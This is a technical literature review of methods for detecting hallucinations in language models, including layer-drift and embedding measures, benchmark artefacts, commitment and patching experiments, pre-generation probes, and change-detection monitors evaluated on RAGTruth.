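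Drift measures catch a made-up answer more easily when it brings in vocabulary from another field. Marín asked someone without expert knowledge to answer 212 questions from memory and to make up whatever they didn't know. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, this person described the repair of misfolded proteins, which introduced words that don't belong in the answer. When asked about a type of pension account, they invented a tax and an age limit but kept to the vocabulary of pension rules.

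The test compared how close the true answer and an invented one were to the question. Depending on the encoder, the true answer was closer in 69% to 78% of pairs. The rate was 88% for subjects where an answer describes how something in the world works, but only 57% for those where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming. These rates overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a monitor has only one answer at a time and no correct answer to compare it with. One person also wrote all the invented answers, and a model's mistakes may differ from them.

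Marín's own measure uses only the direction of the step from question to answer, not its length. It compares that direction with the direction seen in answers known to be sound.

```
step(q, r)  =  embedding of answer r − embedding of question q,
               scaled to length 1
μ           =  average step over verified question-answer pairs,
               scaled to length 1
index       =  cosine of the angle between step(q, r) and μ
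```

To test the prediction about errors in the right frame, Marín used TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, each with a true and a false answer. The directional index had an AUROC of 0.54 when Marín computed μ from separate questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Plain cosine similarity scored 0.37, below chance, because the false answers tended to lie closer to their questions than the true ones did.

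This supports the practical claim that distance from the question is a bad guide to truth. It doesn't fully support the stronger claim that true and false answers are inseparable, since reversing the measure would turn its score of 0.37 into 0.63. A trained classifier using the same embeddings reached 0.73. Marín attributes that to style, because true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged, and false ones short and confident. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the paired answers differ in style as well as fact, so they don't isolate the case of Sydney and Canberra. Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis and offers no general proof.

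On 102 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, the directional index scored 13 AUROC points lower than a standard program that judges whether one text follows from another. Marín's explanation is that these biographies contain both invented episodes and wrong details, and the index can detect only the invented episodes. That fits the theory, but Marín doesn't report how many errors of each kind the biographies contain.

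The same limit probably weakens SelfCheck-BERTScore. BERTScore averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so one changed year among a dozen matching words makes little difference, as with Varnholt's place of death. The score may therefore miss a guessed birth year even when the year changes from one sample to the next. A measure of whether the samples agree on the answer, such as semantic entropy, avoids this problem unless the model guesses the same wrong year every time.

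### Movement between layers

A wrong year might change the model's internal states even if it doesn't change the text's embedding. The simplest internal measure is how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as one half of a label-free detector. At each layer, it selects the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the answer, averages their hidden states, and measures how far the average moves by the next layer.

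```
drift  =  1/(L − 1)  ×  sum over layers l = 1 … L − 1 of
          ‖ average state at layer l + 1  −  average state at layer l ‖
```

L is the number of layers, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Drift is the average length of a step, regardless of where the path leads. For example, if each state is two numbers, a path from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and back has two steps of length 5, so its drift is 5 even though it ends where it began.

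Ding and colleagues expect good answers to have high drift, because they take movement between layers as a sign that the model is refining the meaning. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers had lower drift than its right ones, as expected, with an AUROC of 0.76. The other half of their detector, the spread of token states within a layer, scored 0.74. On reading-comprehension questions, drift alone scored from 0.60 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.95 for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Drift beat token entropy for all four models tested, but only narrowly for that version of Llama, where entropy scored 0.93.

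These numbers may not measure a change in meaning. The selected tokens can differ from one layer to the next, which changes the average even if no token's state changes. The distances are also unscaled, so longer state vectors increase the drift. Ding and colleagues don't include answer length among their seven baselines, although in other work length alone has performed as well as elaborate detectors.

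In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) starts from the opposite expectation, that true statements follow a smooth path through the layers and hallucinations follow an erratic one. The experiments ran 1,000 short statements through GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Some statements came from TruthfulQA, and others were simple facts and altered versions of them, such as "Water boils at 150°C at sea level".

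The average step between layers was the same length for true and false (hallucinated) statements, at 0.263 in the first run and 0.22 in the second. In the second run the false statements oscillated more, scoring 2.85 against 2.16. That difference is about half a standard deviation and gives Mir's expectation some support. The two groups differed far more in a quantity called alignment, which in the first run ended at 0.86 for true statements and −0.29 for false ones. Mir interprets this as semantic drift away from the truth.

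Alignment, however, depends on truth labels. To compute it, Mir embeds the statement with a separate sentence encoder and calls the result the ground truth, although it encodes the statement itself, whether true or false. Two small networks then map GPT-2's states and this embedding into a common space. Training pulls the two together when the label is "true" and pushes them apart when it is "false", so the large gap in alignment is what the training was designed to produce. The gap shows that a classifier can learn to separate these statements, but a monitor without labels could not have found the direction of the supposed drift.

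The size of the gap is also doubtful. Mir reports an AUROC of 0.96 on the full 1,000 statements, but 800 of those were training data. Balanced accuracy on the 200 held back was about 0.73, which is probably the best guide to performance on new statements. One chart's caption gives the alignment of true and false statements as about −0.15 and −0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above.

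### Why the signs disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of drift. Ding and colleagues measure the length of each step, while Mir measures change of direction relative to a target learned from labels. A false statement could fit both descriptions if its steps were short but in the wrong direction.

The two studies disagree less on step length alone. Ding and colleagues found shorter steps in wrong answers, while Mir found no difference. Mir scales every state to length 1 before measuring, which would remove the difference if it arises only because wrong answers have shorter state vectors. Ding and colleagues' models also wrote out solutions to problems, where a wrong answer may come with skimpy or muddled working, while GPT-2 in Mir's study only read prepared sentences. The models are also years apart. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same answers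 from the same model, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributes.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) suggests that whether hallucinated answers drift more or less than correct ones may depend on the task. It tests a single-number version of another layer-drift detector, HalluShift, on Llama-3.3-70B. This version takes the cosine distance between the states at 60% and 85% of the model's depth and treats a large distance as a sign of hallucination. AUROC was 0.31 on one collection of questions, 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on answers written from supplied documents. On the first collection, hallucinated answers tended to move less between layers, as Ding and colleagues would expect, while on the last there was almost no difference. If the direction depends on the task, even a label-free measure needs labelled examples from that task to establish whether high or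 low drift signals hallucination.

The hidden states of an answer form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Drift over time is a change across tokens, so even a reliable difference between layers would not be drift over time.

```
              token 40     token 41     token 42
layer 32         •  - - - ->  •  - - - ->  •       over time
                 ^            ^            ^
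layer 31         •            •            •
                 ^            ^            ^
layer 30         •            •            •       through the layers
```

D²HScore measures how a token's representation changes from layer to layer as the model processes it. A large change at token 40 doesn't mean that the meaning of the text has drifted since token 1, and a warning depends on that drift along the text. A monitor could compute the change across layers at each token and watch whether it varies along the text, but this would be a different measurement, and how soon such signals respond to an error is a separate question. D²HScore instead selects tokens by the attention they receive from the last token of the answer and combines the values across layers and tokens into one score. A low score doesn't show whether the answer went wrong at the start or at the end.

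### Tests that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu are mainly concerned that many published detection scores reflect how researchers built the tests. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six question-and-answer datasets. They report that in four of these, the model's input contains both a correct and a false answer, and that another model often wrote the false one on request. The wording of such answers can differ in ways unrelated to what the tested model knows.

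A comparison of vocabulary alone, without a language model, distinguished false answers from reference answers with an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular collection whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. The AUROC was 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector that scores 0.95 on HaluEval may therefore have learned only to recognize how ChatGPT writes when asked for false answers.

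A rerun gives more direct evidence. One of the 22 methods is DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's new probe, which is trained on labelled answers to use the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to HaluEval questions. Marín's experiments support the same conclusion. Picking the true answer by its closeness to the question worked in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs in which a person had made up the false answer.

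Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was tested with all 22 methods. Four methods were tested on all twelve models, which came from several developers and ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. These are the four methods' average AUROCs on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, a collection covering several subjects.

| Method | Trained on labels? | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe of one token at one layer | yes | 0.71 | 0.88 |
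| DRIFT, differences between layers | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Upper-layer states without the differences | yes | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT with ten new samples | no | 0.54 | 0.56 |

All three trained probes hold up, but the label-free method does not. The probe in the third row is the most relevant to drift, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave it the upper-layer states but not the movement between them. It did at least as well as DRIFT on average. So the upper layers contain information about errors, but measuring how the state moves between layers added nothing to it. SAPLMA (2023) uses a single state, so it doesn't measure movement either.

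The remaining scores may still be too high. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated text, and one of their diagrams shows the wording comparison performing at chance on it, but their main results table gives 0.77. Marín lists HaluBench among the datasets whose false answers come from a model prompted to produce them. If that is right, part of the 0.88 comes from a weaker form of the same artefact. The probes also transfer poorly. DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth, where human experts marked the errors in answers written from supplied documents.

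Of the six collections, RAGTruth is the least open to this objection, and SAPLMA and DRIFT scored 0.46 and 0.47 there even when trained on it. The paper's text says all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its results table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method listed at 0.78 is a trained probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten samples. If that score is correct, it is the best result on RAGTruth, and it comes from differences between samples rather than movement between layers. If it is a misprint, none of the methods worked on RAGTruth.

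Hussain and Kantarcioglu take their RAGTruth results as showing the limits of detection from hidden states, but a larger training set might have helped their probes. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, and their largest probe has about 49,000 inputs. The errors are evidently detectable by some means, since HALT, which had far more training data including RAGTruth, scored 0.71 on RAGTruth, and a text classifier trained specifically on it scored 0.83.

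These findings affect some of the earlier figures more than others. Mir's are the most vulnerable, because half of the method is an embedding of the statement's wording, and the statements come from TruthfulQA and from deliberately altered pairs. HALT was trained partly on HaluEval, but its lead over a classifier given the same answers as text suggests that it learned more than style. The correlation of −0.41 doesn't have this problem, because LLaMa2 wrote the biographies freely and the fact-checking came afterwards. The near-chance SelfCheckGPT scores in the table don't directly contradict that correlation, because that version checks for contradictions between samples instead of averaging their similarity, and it scored answers to questions rather than sentences in a biography.

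Ding and colleagues' 0.76 also comes from answers the model wrote itself, not false answers planted in the prompt. A program marked the model's answers by exact match. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test D²HScore, and their result for HalluShift, the most similar of the 22, is a reason for caution about other tasks but does not refute the 0.76. The evidence so far that less movement between layers goes with error comes mostly from mathematics and multiple-choice or comprehension questions, where each answer gets a single mark. The measure has not yet been tested on picking out a false sentence in a biography.

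## When an error becomes settled

Researchers computed most of these measures on finished answers, so the results don't show when each error became hard to avoid. A monitor can give a gradual warning only if the error becomes likely gradually. Suppose someone stops the model at several points in Edda Varnholt's biography and has it continue 100 times from each. The number of continuations that mention a false prize might rise from 10 after the first sentence to 30, then 60, then 90, and a monitor could in principle follow the rise. But the number might also stay at 20 until the model writes "She won", and then jump to 100. In that case the error becomes settled within two tokens, and nothing before them distinguishes this biography from the 80 continuations without a prize.

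### One prompt, two outcomes

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for the moment of commitment by running 61 prompts 20 times each on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers. The prompts included plain factual ones, arithmetic, false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and invented things such as the Edict of Valstrom. The temperature was 0.7, so the model picked at random among likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. A program searched each completion for listed words and labelled it correct, hallucinated or neither.

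For 27 of the 61 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. These 27 included 12 of the 14 false-premise prompts. (One of the paper's tables lists 13, but the full list of prompts shows 12, which also fits the total.) The prompt about the Edict of Valstrom was not among the 27, because 19 of its 20 completions were hallucinated.

Since the prompt is the same every time, the hidden states are the same until the model picks its first token. Akarlar saved six correct and six hallucinated runs for each prompt and averaged the next-token probabilities within each group. The KL divergence between the two averages is zero when they are identical and grows the more they differ. It was therefore zero before the first token. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, it passed Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 immediately after the first token. In the other two, both arithmetic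 prompts, it did so one token later. Akarlar concludes that no prompt showed gradual drift.

The experiment gave drift little chance to appear. One prompt reads "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", and the model continues with either Naypyidaw, which is correct, or Yangon. The first token already belongs to the answer, so the model generates no earlier text in which it could drift. The divergence will also jump whenever two groups of texts start with different words, even if both groups are correct. Comparing two groups of correct runs would show how much of the jump comes from wording, but Akarlar doesn't report such a comparison. Akarlar also acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the fork, not its mechanism.

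The Amazon prompt is less clear-cut than the capital of Myanmar. Both sample continuations in the paper begin with "it", and the correct one continues "is called the Amazon River" before rejecting the premise, so a reader could not tell them apart by their first token. The experiment does show the narrower point that on many prompts a small model can end up right or wrong through random choices alone, and a monitor that sees only the prompt cannot predict which.

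### Corrupting and repairing a run

Akarlar then used a technique called activation patching to test whether a correct run could be turned into a hallucinated one, and vice versa. To corrupt a correct run, the experimenter lets the model write its first token, then replaces the hidden state at one chosen layer with the state saved from a hallucinated run of the same prompt. The later layers compute the next token from the replacement, and the model continues writing as usual. If the finished text is now false, the patch has corrupted the run. Repair does the reverse, placing a state from a correct run in a hallucinated one.

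| Patch after the first token | Outcome | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state into a correct run, best layer | becomes wrong | 87.5% |
| The same, average of all layers | becomes wrong | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a wrong run, best layer | becomes correct | 33.3% |
| The same, average of all layers | becomes correct | 16.0% |
| Correct state from a different prompt into a wrong run | becomes correct | 12.5% |
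| No patch, prompt simply run again | is correct | 10.4% |

Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to climb out of. If that is right, a small change to the model's hidden state may no longer be enough to correct an error, even when a monitor detects it shortly after it begins.

However, the asymmetry may exist simply because the model gets these prompts wrong more often than right. Across the 27 prompts in the first experiment, 55% of completions were hallucinated and 32% were correct. A patch that only made the model choose again would therefore corrupt more runs than it repaired. The imbalance was probably greater for the eight prompts in the patching experiment, which produced a correct answer only 10.4% of the time when run again. The 87.5% figure should be compared with how often correct runs go wrong when the model continues them from the same point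 without a patch, but Akarlar doesn't report that rate.

The repair rates are also very noisy. Each comes from 24 trials, and 33.3% is the highest rate among 28 layers. The same repair, at layer 20 just after the first token, appears in different parts of the paper with success rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. Akarlar also reports that repair at this layer improves from 12.5% to 33.3% when the patch lasts for four tokens instead of one, but this gain is no larger than the spread among repeats of the one-token patch. These results all come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and notes that larger models, or models trained to follow instructions, may behave differently.

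### When the answer comes later in the sentence

When a model answers in a full sentence, it may write a few words before the answer itself. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) collected 500 such responses from Qwen3.5-9B and aligned them at the first token of the answer. At each position, they added up the probabilities of every token that could start a correct answer. For St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, these include "Saint", "St" and "C". Two or more tokens before the answer, this sum separated right from wrong responses no better than chance. It separated them best at the answer's first token and fell back to chance within a few tokens.

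This measure would almost inevitably suggest a sudden commitment, because while the model is still writing "The cathedral is known as", the next token is almost certain not to be "Saint", even if the model's internal state already determines the name. Computing the sum also requires the correct answer, so it can't serve as an alarm. A more useful result from the same answers is that the entropy of the next-token probabilities was higher on average in wrong answers at every position, both before and after the answer. However, this looks like a steady difference between hard and easy questions, and the entropies of individual right and wrong answers overlapped heavily at the answer token.

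*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids the problem with the next token by using questions with a fixed set of possible answers. At each point before the model states its answer, the paper estimates which one the model is heading for. Commitment is the earliest point at which the model's eventual answer leads by a set margin and is not overtaken again. A model can therefore commit to a wrong answer before stating it, which could allow some early warning. But commitment can be identified only in retrospect, because the definition depends on what the model writes later. Detecting commitment would also not be enough to identify an error, since models commit early to right answers too.

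Yeom and colleagues also gave short factual questions to nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models usually begin their response with the answer itself. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, tokens that could start the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The share was higher in larger models. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a suitable first token and went wrong afterwards, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" and the correct answer was Adam Smith.

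Yeom and colleagues take this as evidence that the right answer was available, but "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was always going to continue with "Levine". The evidence is clearer when the model produced a first token that fits no correct name, despite that combined probability of at least 0.2. Such cases make up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers. In both kinds of case, the outcome seems to be decided within the first few tokens of a name, which is too few for a monitor to track a gradual drift.

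### Predicting errors from the question

Some of the risk is visible before the model writes anything. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* trains a probe on the hidden states of the prompt to predict the share of wrong answers among ten samples. This share is the "soft target". If seven of the ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.7, whereas a single sample would only show right or wrong. The probe also learns attention weights, which let it rely more on some words of the prompt than on others.

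In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the states of one middle layer. Their probe is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name, and it doesn't measure drift along a text. *DRIFT* and the paper on soft-target attention probing also report results for probes that can read the answer, which shows how much the answer adds. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over five models for soft-target attention probing and three for DRIFT, none larger than nine billion parameters.

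| Probe | Questions | Question only | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-target | SQuAD, about Wikipedia passages | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Soft-target | Natural Questions, from Google searches | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Soft-target | HotpotQA, combining several facts | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DRIFT | TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | NQ-Open, from Google searches | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | WebQuestions, about named things | 0.81 | 0.85 |
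| DRIFT | MMLU-Pro, professional multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Scores varied by model, from 0.59 to 0.86 for the soft-target probe on questions alone and from 0.71 to 0.87 for DRIFT. Question length was a much weaker predictor in the soft-target study, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The models wrote their own answers, so the objection about planted false answers in some detection benchmarks doesn't apply to these scores. The DRIFT figures may be a little high because Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each pair of model and dataset.

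In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) add a few trainable vectors to the model's input and train them together with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on general knowledge, school mathematics and medical questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, PEP did better before the model answered than an ordinary linear probe did afterward. The ordinary probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82. PEP is the stronger method, so this result doesn't mean that the answer contains no further information.

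These probes may be recognising something fairly crude. Akarlar trained one on the prompts of the repeated-sampling experiment, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 at identifying those that mostly led to hallucinations. But it did not reliably distinguish between prompts of the same kind. Apparently it had learned that a question about an invented treaty is riskier than an arithmetic question. PEP also transferred badly. When Mrykhin and Malykh, using a different model (Gemma 3), trained it on two of their datasets and tested it on the third, it scored only 0.52 to 0.63. DRIFT transferred better, mostly scoring between 0.72 and 0.88 on questions alone, perhaps because three of its four datasets contain similar factual questions.

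### What is left for drift to add

For short answers, giving the probe the entire answer adds between 0 and about 7 AUROC points on average compared with giving it only the question. This gain includes any information from the wrong answer itself, which an early warning would not have. A drift measure could score an AUROC of 0.80 on such questions only because some are harder than others. To show that drift adds information, the measure would have to beat a probe given only the question, as well as random alarms and a token count.

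Longer answers give a signal more room to develop. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their probe on progressively longer portions of each answer to the MMLU-Pro questions, which often involve several steps of reasoning. AUROC rose steadily, by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the whole. This is some of the best evidence here for a signal that builds up, but like the position curves it is an average, which can hide abrupt jumps in single answers. The probe was also trained only on complete answers, and it may do worse on fragments for that reason alone.

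A probe of the prompt also can't locate the first error in a long answer, or tell the correct runs of Akarlar's 27 prompts from the hallucinated ones. A signal measured during writing could help with both, provided it appears before the false fact.

### A window of 57 tokens

Two preprints by Ruddell, *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) and its sequel, *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (2026), do report an experiment with a long warning before a wrong answer. Neither has been peer reviewed. Ruddell works at a company, SnailSafe.ai, and has proposed tests of this kind to NIST, the American standards agency. The exact detection thresholds are available only on request.

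The measure, called trajectory tension, is the size of the hidden state's acceleration divided by the size of its velocity. Velocity is how far and in what direction the state moves in one step, and acceleration is how much that movement changes from one step to the next. Tension is 0 if the state keeps moving the same distance in the same direction, and 2 if it turns round and goes back the same distance.

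The main test is a small arithmetic problem: take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell counts three steps, which gives an answer of 36. A second version of the prompt adds the claim that reading the problem is also a step, which leads the model to 12 × 4 = 48. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered 48. Its tension rose sharply at token 37, and by Ruddell's measure it committed to the answer 57 tokens later, at token 94.

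This may not have been an error. If reading the problem counts as a step, 48 is the right answer, and the model followed its instructions. The tension may reflect a conflict between the usual meaning of "step" and the definition in the prompt. A model that invents a date for someone's death isn't following any such instruction.

The result is also fragile. The spike appeared under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. When Ruddell ran the problem 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, it appeared in only 17 runs, and 31 of the 48 commitments came without a spike. It disappeared with the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Phi-3-mini was trained to work with these markers, so the warning occurs only outside the model's normal use. On a second problem, where the model was instructed to work out 2 + 3 × 6 by adding first,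 total tension was 19.5 times as high as with correct instructions, but only 1.04 times as high when the template was used.

Ruddell tried the same test on larger models and found no other early signal.

| Model | Chat template | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | off | 57 tokens before commitment |
| Phi-3-mini | on | none |
| Phi-3-medium | on | 1 token after |
| Qwen2.5-72B | on | none |
| Qwen2.5-72B | off | 24 tokens after |
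| Llama-3.3-70B | on or off | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | on | none |

Each row comes from a single run per setting. Ruddell got nearly the same figures for Phi-3-mini on a second computer, but greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, so the second run confirms the calculation without adding an independent case. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate.

### The missing signal for hallucinations

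Ruddell also tested factual prompts and found no predictive signal in 72 runs. This is weaker evidence than 72 independent hallucinations would provide, because the runs used only nine prompts, each in eight combinations of model and setting. With 72 independent hallucinations, a detector able to catch just 5% of them would miss all 72 only about one time in 40. Three of the prompts ask about obscure facts, such as Boltzmann's final note. Three have false premises, such as Einstein failing mathematics, and three concern things the models couldn't know about, such as a fictional safety report from 2026.

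Ruddell didn't systematically save or classify the answers, so nobody can say how many of the 72 were hallucinations. The story about Einstein is a well-known myth, and a model may well have corrected it. Without the chat template, Phi-3-mini committed at token 86 on that prompt, compared with tokens 2 to 26 on the other false premises. Ruddell accepts that the model may have been questioning the premise.

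Some of the 72 runs committed too early to give a warning, whatever was happening inside the model. A spike counts only if it lasts for three tokens in a row, so a model that commits at token 2 has no time to produce one first.

Ruddell argues that tension arises when a model has learned the right answer and something forces it towards a wrong one, and that a model inventing a fact has no learned answer to conflict with the invention. This is plausible and fits the arithmetic results. It doesn't support Ruddell's wider claim that no instrument based on a model's internal geometry can detect factual hallucination, since probes of hidden states predict wrong factual answers fairly well, even from the question alone. The experiment suggests that this measure, developed on arithmetic with misleading instructions, is a poor candidate for warning of false facts.

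### Which picture fits which task

Early commitment better explains short factual answers. Much of the risk is already present in the question, and the outcome then depends on the first few tokens of a name or number. The evidence comes from several model families, although Akarlar's causal experiment would be too weak to support this conclusion on its own.

A biography may be a long series of such answers, with a new commitment at each name and date. Zhao and colleagues found that a longer preceding text barely affected accuracy and that errors in neighbouring facts were only weakly related, which would fit this account. The risk of error could still rise as the model runs out of facts, even if the model isn't gradually moving towards a particular error. This is an inference, because none of these commitment experiments used biographies.

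The evidence that errors develop gradually is strongest for multi-step reasoning. Including the answer improves the soft-target probe more on HotpotQA than on simpler questions, and DRIFT improves as more of an MMLU-Pro answer appears. Even here, a signal that appears well before the wrong final answer may come after a wrong intermediate step, and so detect the first error late. Checking this requires a truth label for every step, but these studies label only the final answer. Long summaries may also drift gradually from their source, but no one has run a test like Akarlar's on them. De Negri and colleagues found advance signs of repetitive loops in two of three models, so some failures do develop gradually.

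Actually running the thought experiment with Varnholt's biography could settle much of this. Researchers would take long answers with a known first error, have the model continue many times from each of the preceding sentences, and count how often the same error returns. They would compare this with true facts at the same positions in other answers. The experiment would take a lot of compute, but only once per model. If the count climbs over several sentences, they could train a measure that needs less compute to track it. If it jumps at the name or date, a monitor can at most estimate the risk of each fact just before the model writes it.

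## How soon an alarm sounds after an error begins

Measuring how soon an alarm sounds requires knowing where the error begins, but most tests of hallucination detectors label only the answer as a whole. RAGTruth's annotators instead marked each passage that the supplied material contradicted or did not support. Six language models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, wrote the responses, which are answers to questions, summaries and write-ups of data tables.

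Even with these marks, annotators have to judge exactly where an error begins. If Edda Varnholt never won a prize, one annotator might mark "She won a state prize in 1951" from "won" and another from "state". Such labels can therefore barely measure a gap of one or two tokens between an alarm and an onset.

### The first wrong token

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh recomputed the probabilities behind every token in the RAGTruth responses of four open models. They compared the tokens at each position in the false passages with correct tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a false passage from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in the same passage, every measure they tried was only slightly better than guessing.

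This is probably because a model about to invent a detail finds several continuations about equally likely. Once it has written "state", the word "prize" becomes a likely continuation, so the entropy falls even though the claim is still false. A monitor that relies on entropy therefore has one good chance to detect each error.

This signal appears just as the error begins. The model computes its probabilities just before it picks each token, so a program could in principle hold back the first wrong word, but it would get no warning while the model was writing the words before it.

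An AUROC of 0.8 can also mean mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In RAGTruth, a correct token has about a 0.44% chance of being followed by the start of a false passage. If the scores of first wrong tokens and correct tokens are both normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags one correct token in 100 would catch about 13% of the first wrong tokens. For every 10,000 correct tokens, it would catch about 6 real onsets and raise 100 false alarms. Snel and Oh describe their test as simplified rather than a working detector, and they found that the first wrong token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

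They did not test whether the tokens before a false passage carry any signal. For simplicity, they assumed that correct tokens before the first false passage behave like correct tokens after it, though they suggest that surrounding tokens might help predict errors. Their result doesn't rule out an early warning, but it isn't evidence for one.

### Adding up the evidence

A monitor can add up weak evidence over several tokens instead of judging each one separately. Itkin uses quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, to work out how fast such a monitor could react. In the standard problem, which comes from fields such as quality control, a stream of measurements follows one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards. The task is to sound an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it.

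In Itkin's version, every token is either faithful or hallucinated. A hallucinated token is followed by another about 90.7% of the time, so a hallucinated passage averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. The switch between the two states is abrupt because there are only two labels, so we can't infer from it whether anything inside the model changes gradually.

The classic method is the CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It works like this:

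```
evidence from a token  =  ln ( how likely its measurements are in wrong text
                               ÷  how likely they are in correct text )

running total          =  previous total + evidence,
                          or 0 if that would be negative

alarm                     when the running total reaches a threshold h
```

The evidence is positive if the measurements are more typical of wrong text and negative if they are more typical of correct text. The example below applies the rule to the sentence about Varnholt's prize, with invented evidence, an error that begins at token 40 and a threshold of 4.6.

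| Token | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 39 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 40 (onset) | +2.1 | 2.1 |
| 41 | +0.6 | 2.7 |
| 42 | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| 43 | +1.5 | 3.8 |
| 44 | +1.2 | 5.0, alarm |

The alarm comes four tokens after the onset. Without the reset to zero, a long correct passage would push the total far below zero, and the evidence of an error would first have to make up that deficit. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the evidence is computed from the true distributions, a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, gives roughly one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

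Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how quickly any such rule can react. If the false alarms are to come no more often than once in γ correct tokens, and each wrong token supplies D units of evidence on average, then the average delay is at least about

```
ln γ  ÷  D
```

when γ is large. D is the KL divergence between the measurements in wrong and correct text. Itkin estimates it at 3.5 for the measurements used in the study, so with one false alarm per 100 correct tokens the limit is ln 100 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another way of estimating D gives 2.8 and a limit of 1.6 tokens. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats neighbouring tokens as independent. Many of the measurements are running averages or cover several tokens, so each new token adds less evidence than the formula supposes.

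Lorden's bound applies only to monitors that react to an error after it begins. The theory assumes that measurements just before an error look like those in any other correct text, which rules out early warning. If a model did drift measurably before making an error, a monitor could sound an alarm sooner than the bound allows.

### A quarter of the errors, eleven tokens late

Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contained a hallucination. All the detectors used the same 33 measurements of each token, none taken from inside the model that wrote the text. The measurements include whether the word appears in the source, a separate program's score for whether the source supports the sentence, and how unlikely the word is according to a small language model. Itkin set every threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

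| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of them. The last detector is the fastest but catches the fewest onsets, and the average delays exclude missed onsets. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the averages rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector catches less than a third of onsets, but the nonlinear one in the table catches 40%. Later tables give 31% and 34% for what seems to be the same kind of recurrent detector as the one that catches 24%, so these percentages are all approximate.

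Most of the gain in speed comes from judging each token better. Going from the linear score to the recurrent network with CUSUM shortens the delay by 19.3 tokens. The nonlinear score accounts for 12.9 of these, adding up the evidence for 4.5, and the network's memory of earlier text for 1.9, which could be noise. That is discouraging for the idea of drift, since remembering earlier text should help a detector if the text departs from the truth gradually.

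The figures here show what Itkin's rates would mean in use. They are calculated from those rates, not measured, for 1,000 hypothetical responses like those in the test set, each 120 tokens long.

| Of 1,000 responses | Number |
|---|---|
| Contain a hallucination | 349 |
| of which the alarm catches the onset (24%) | about 84 |
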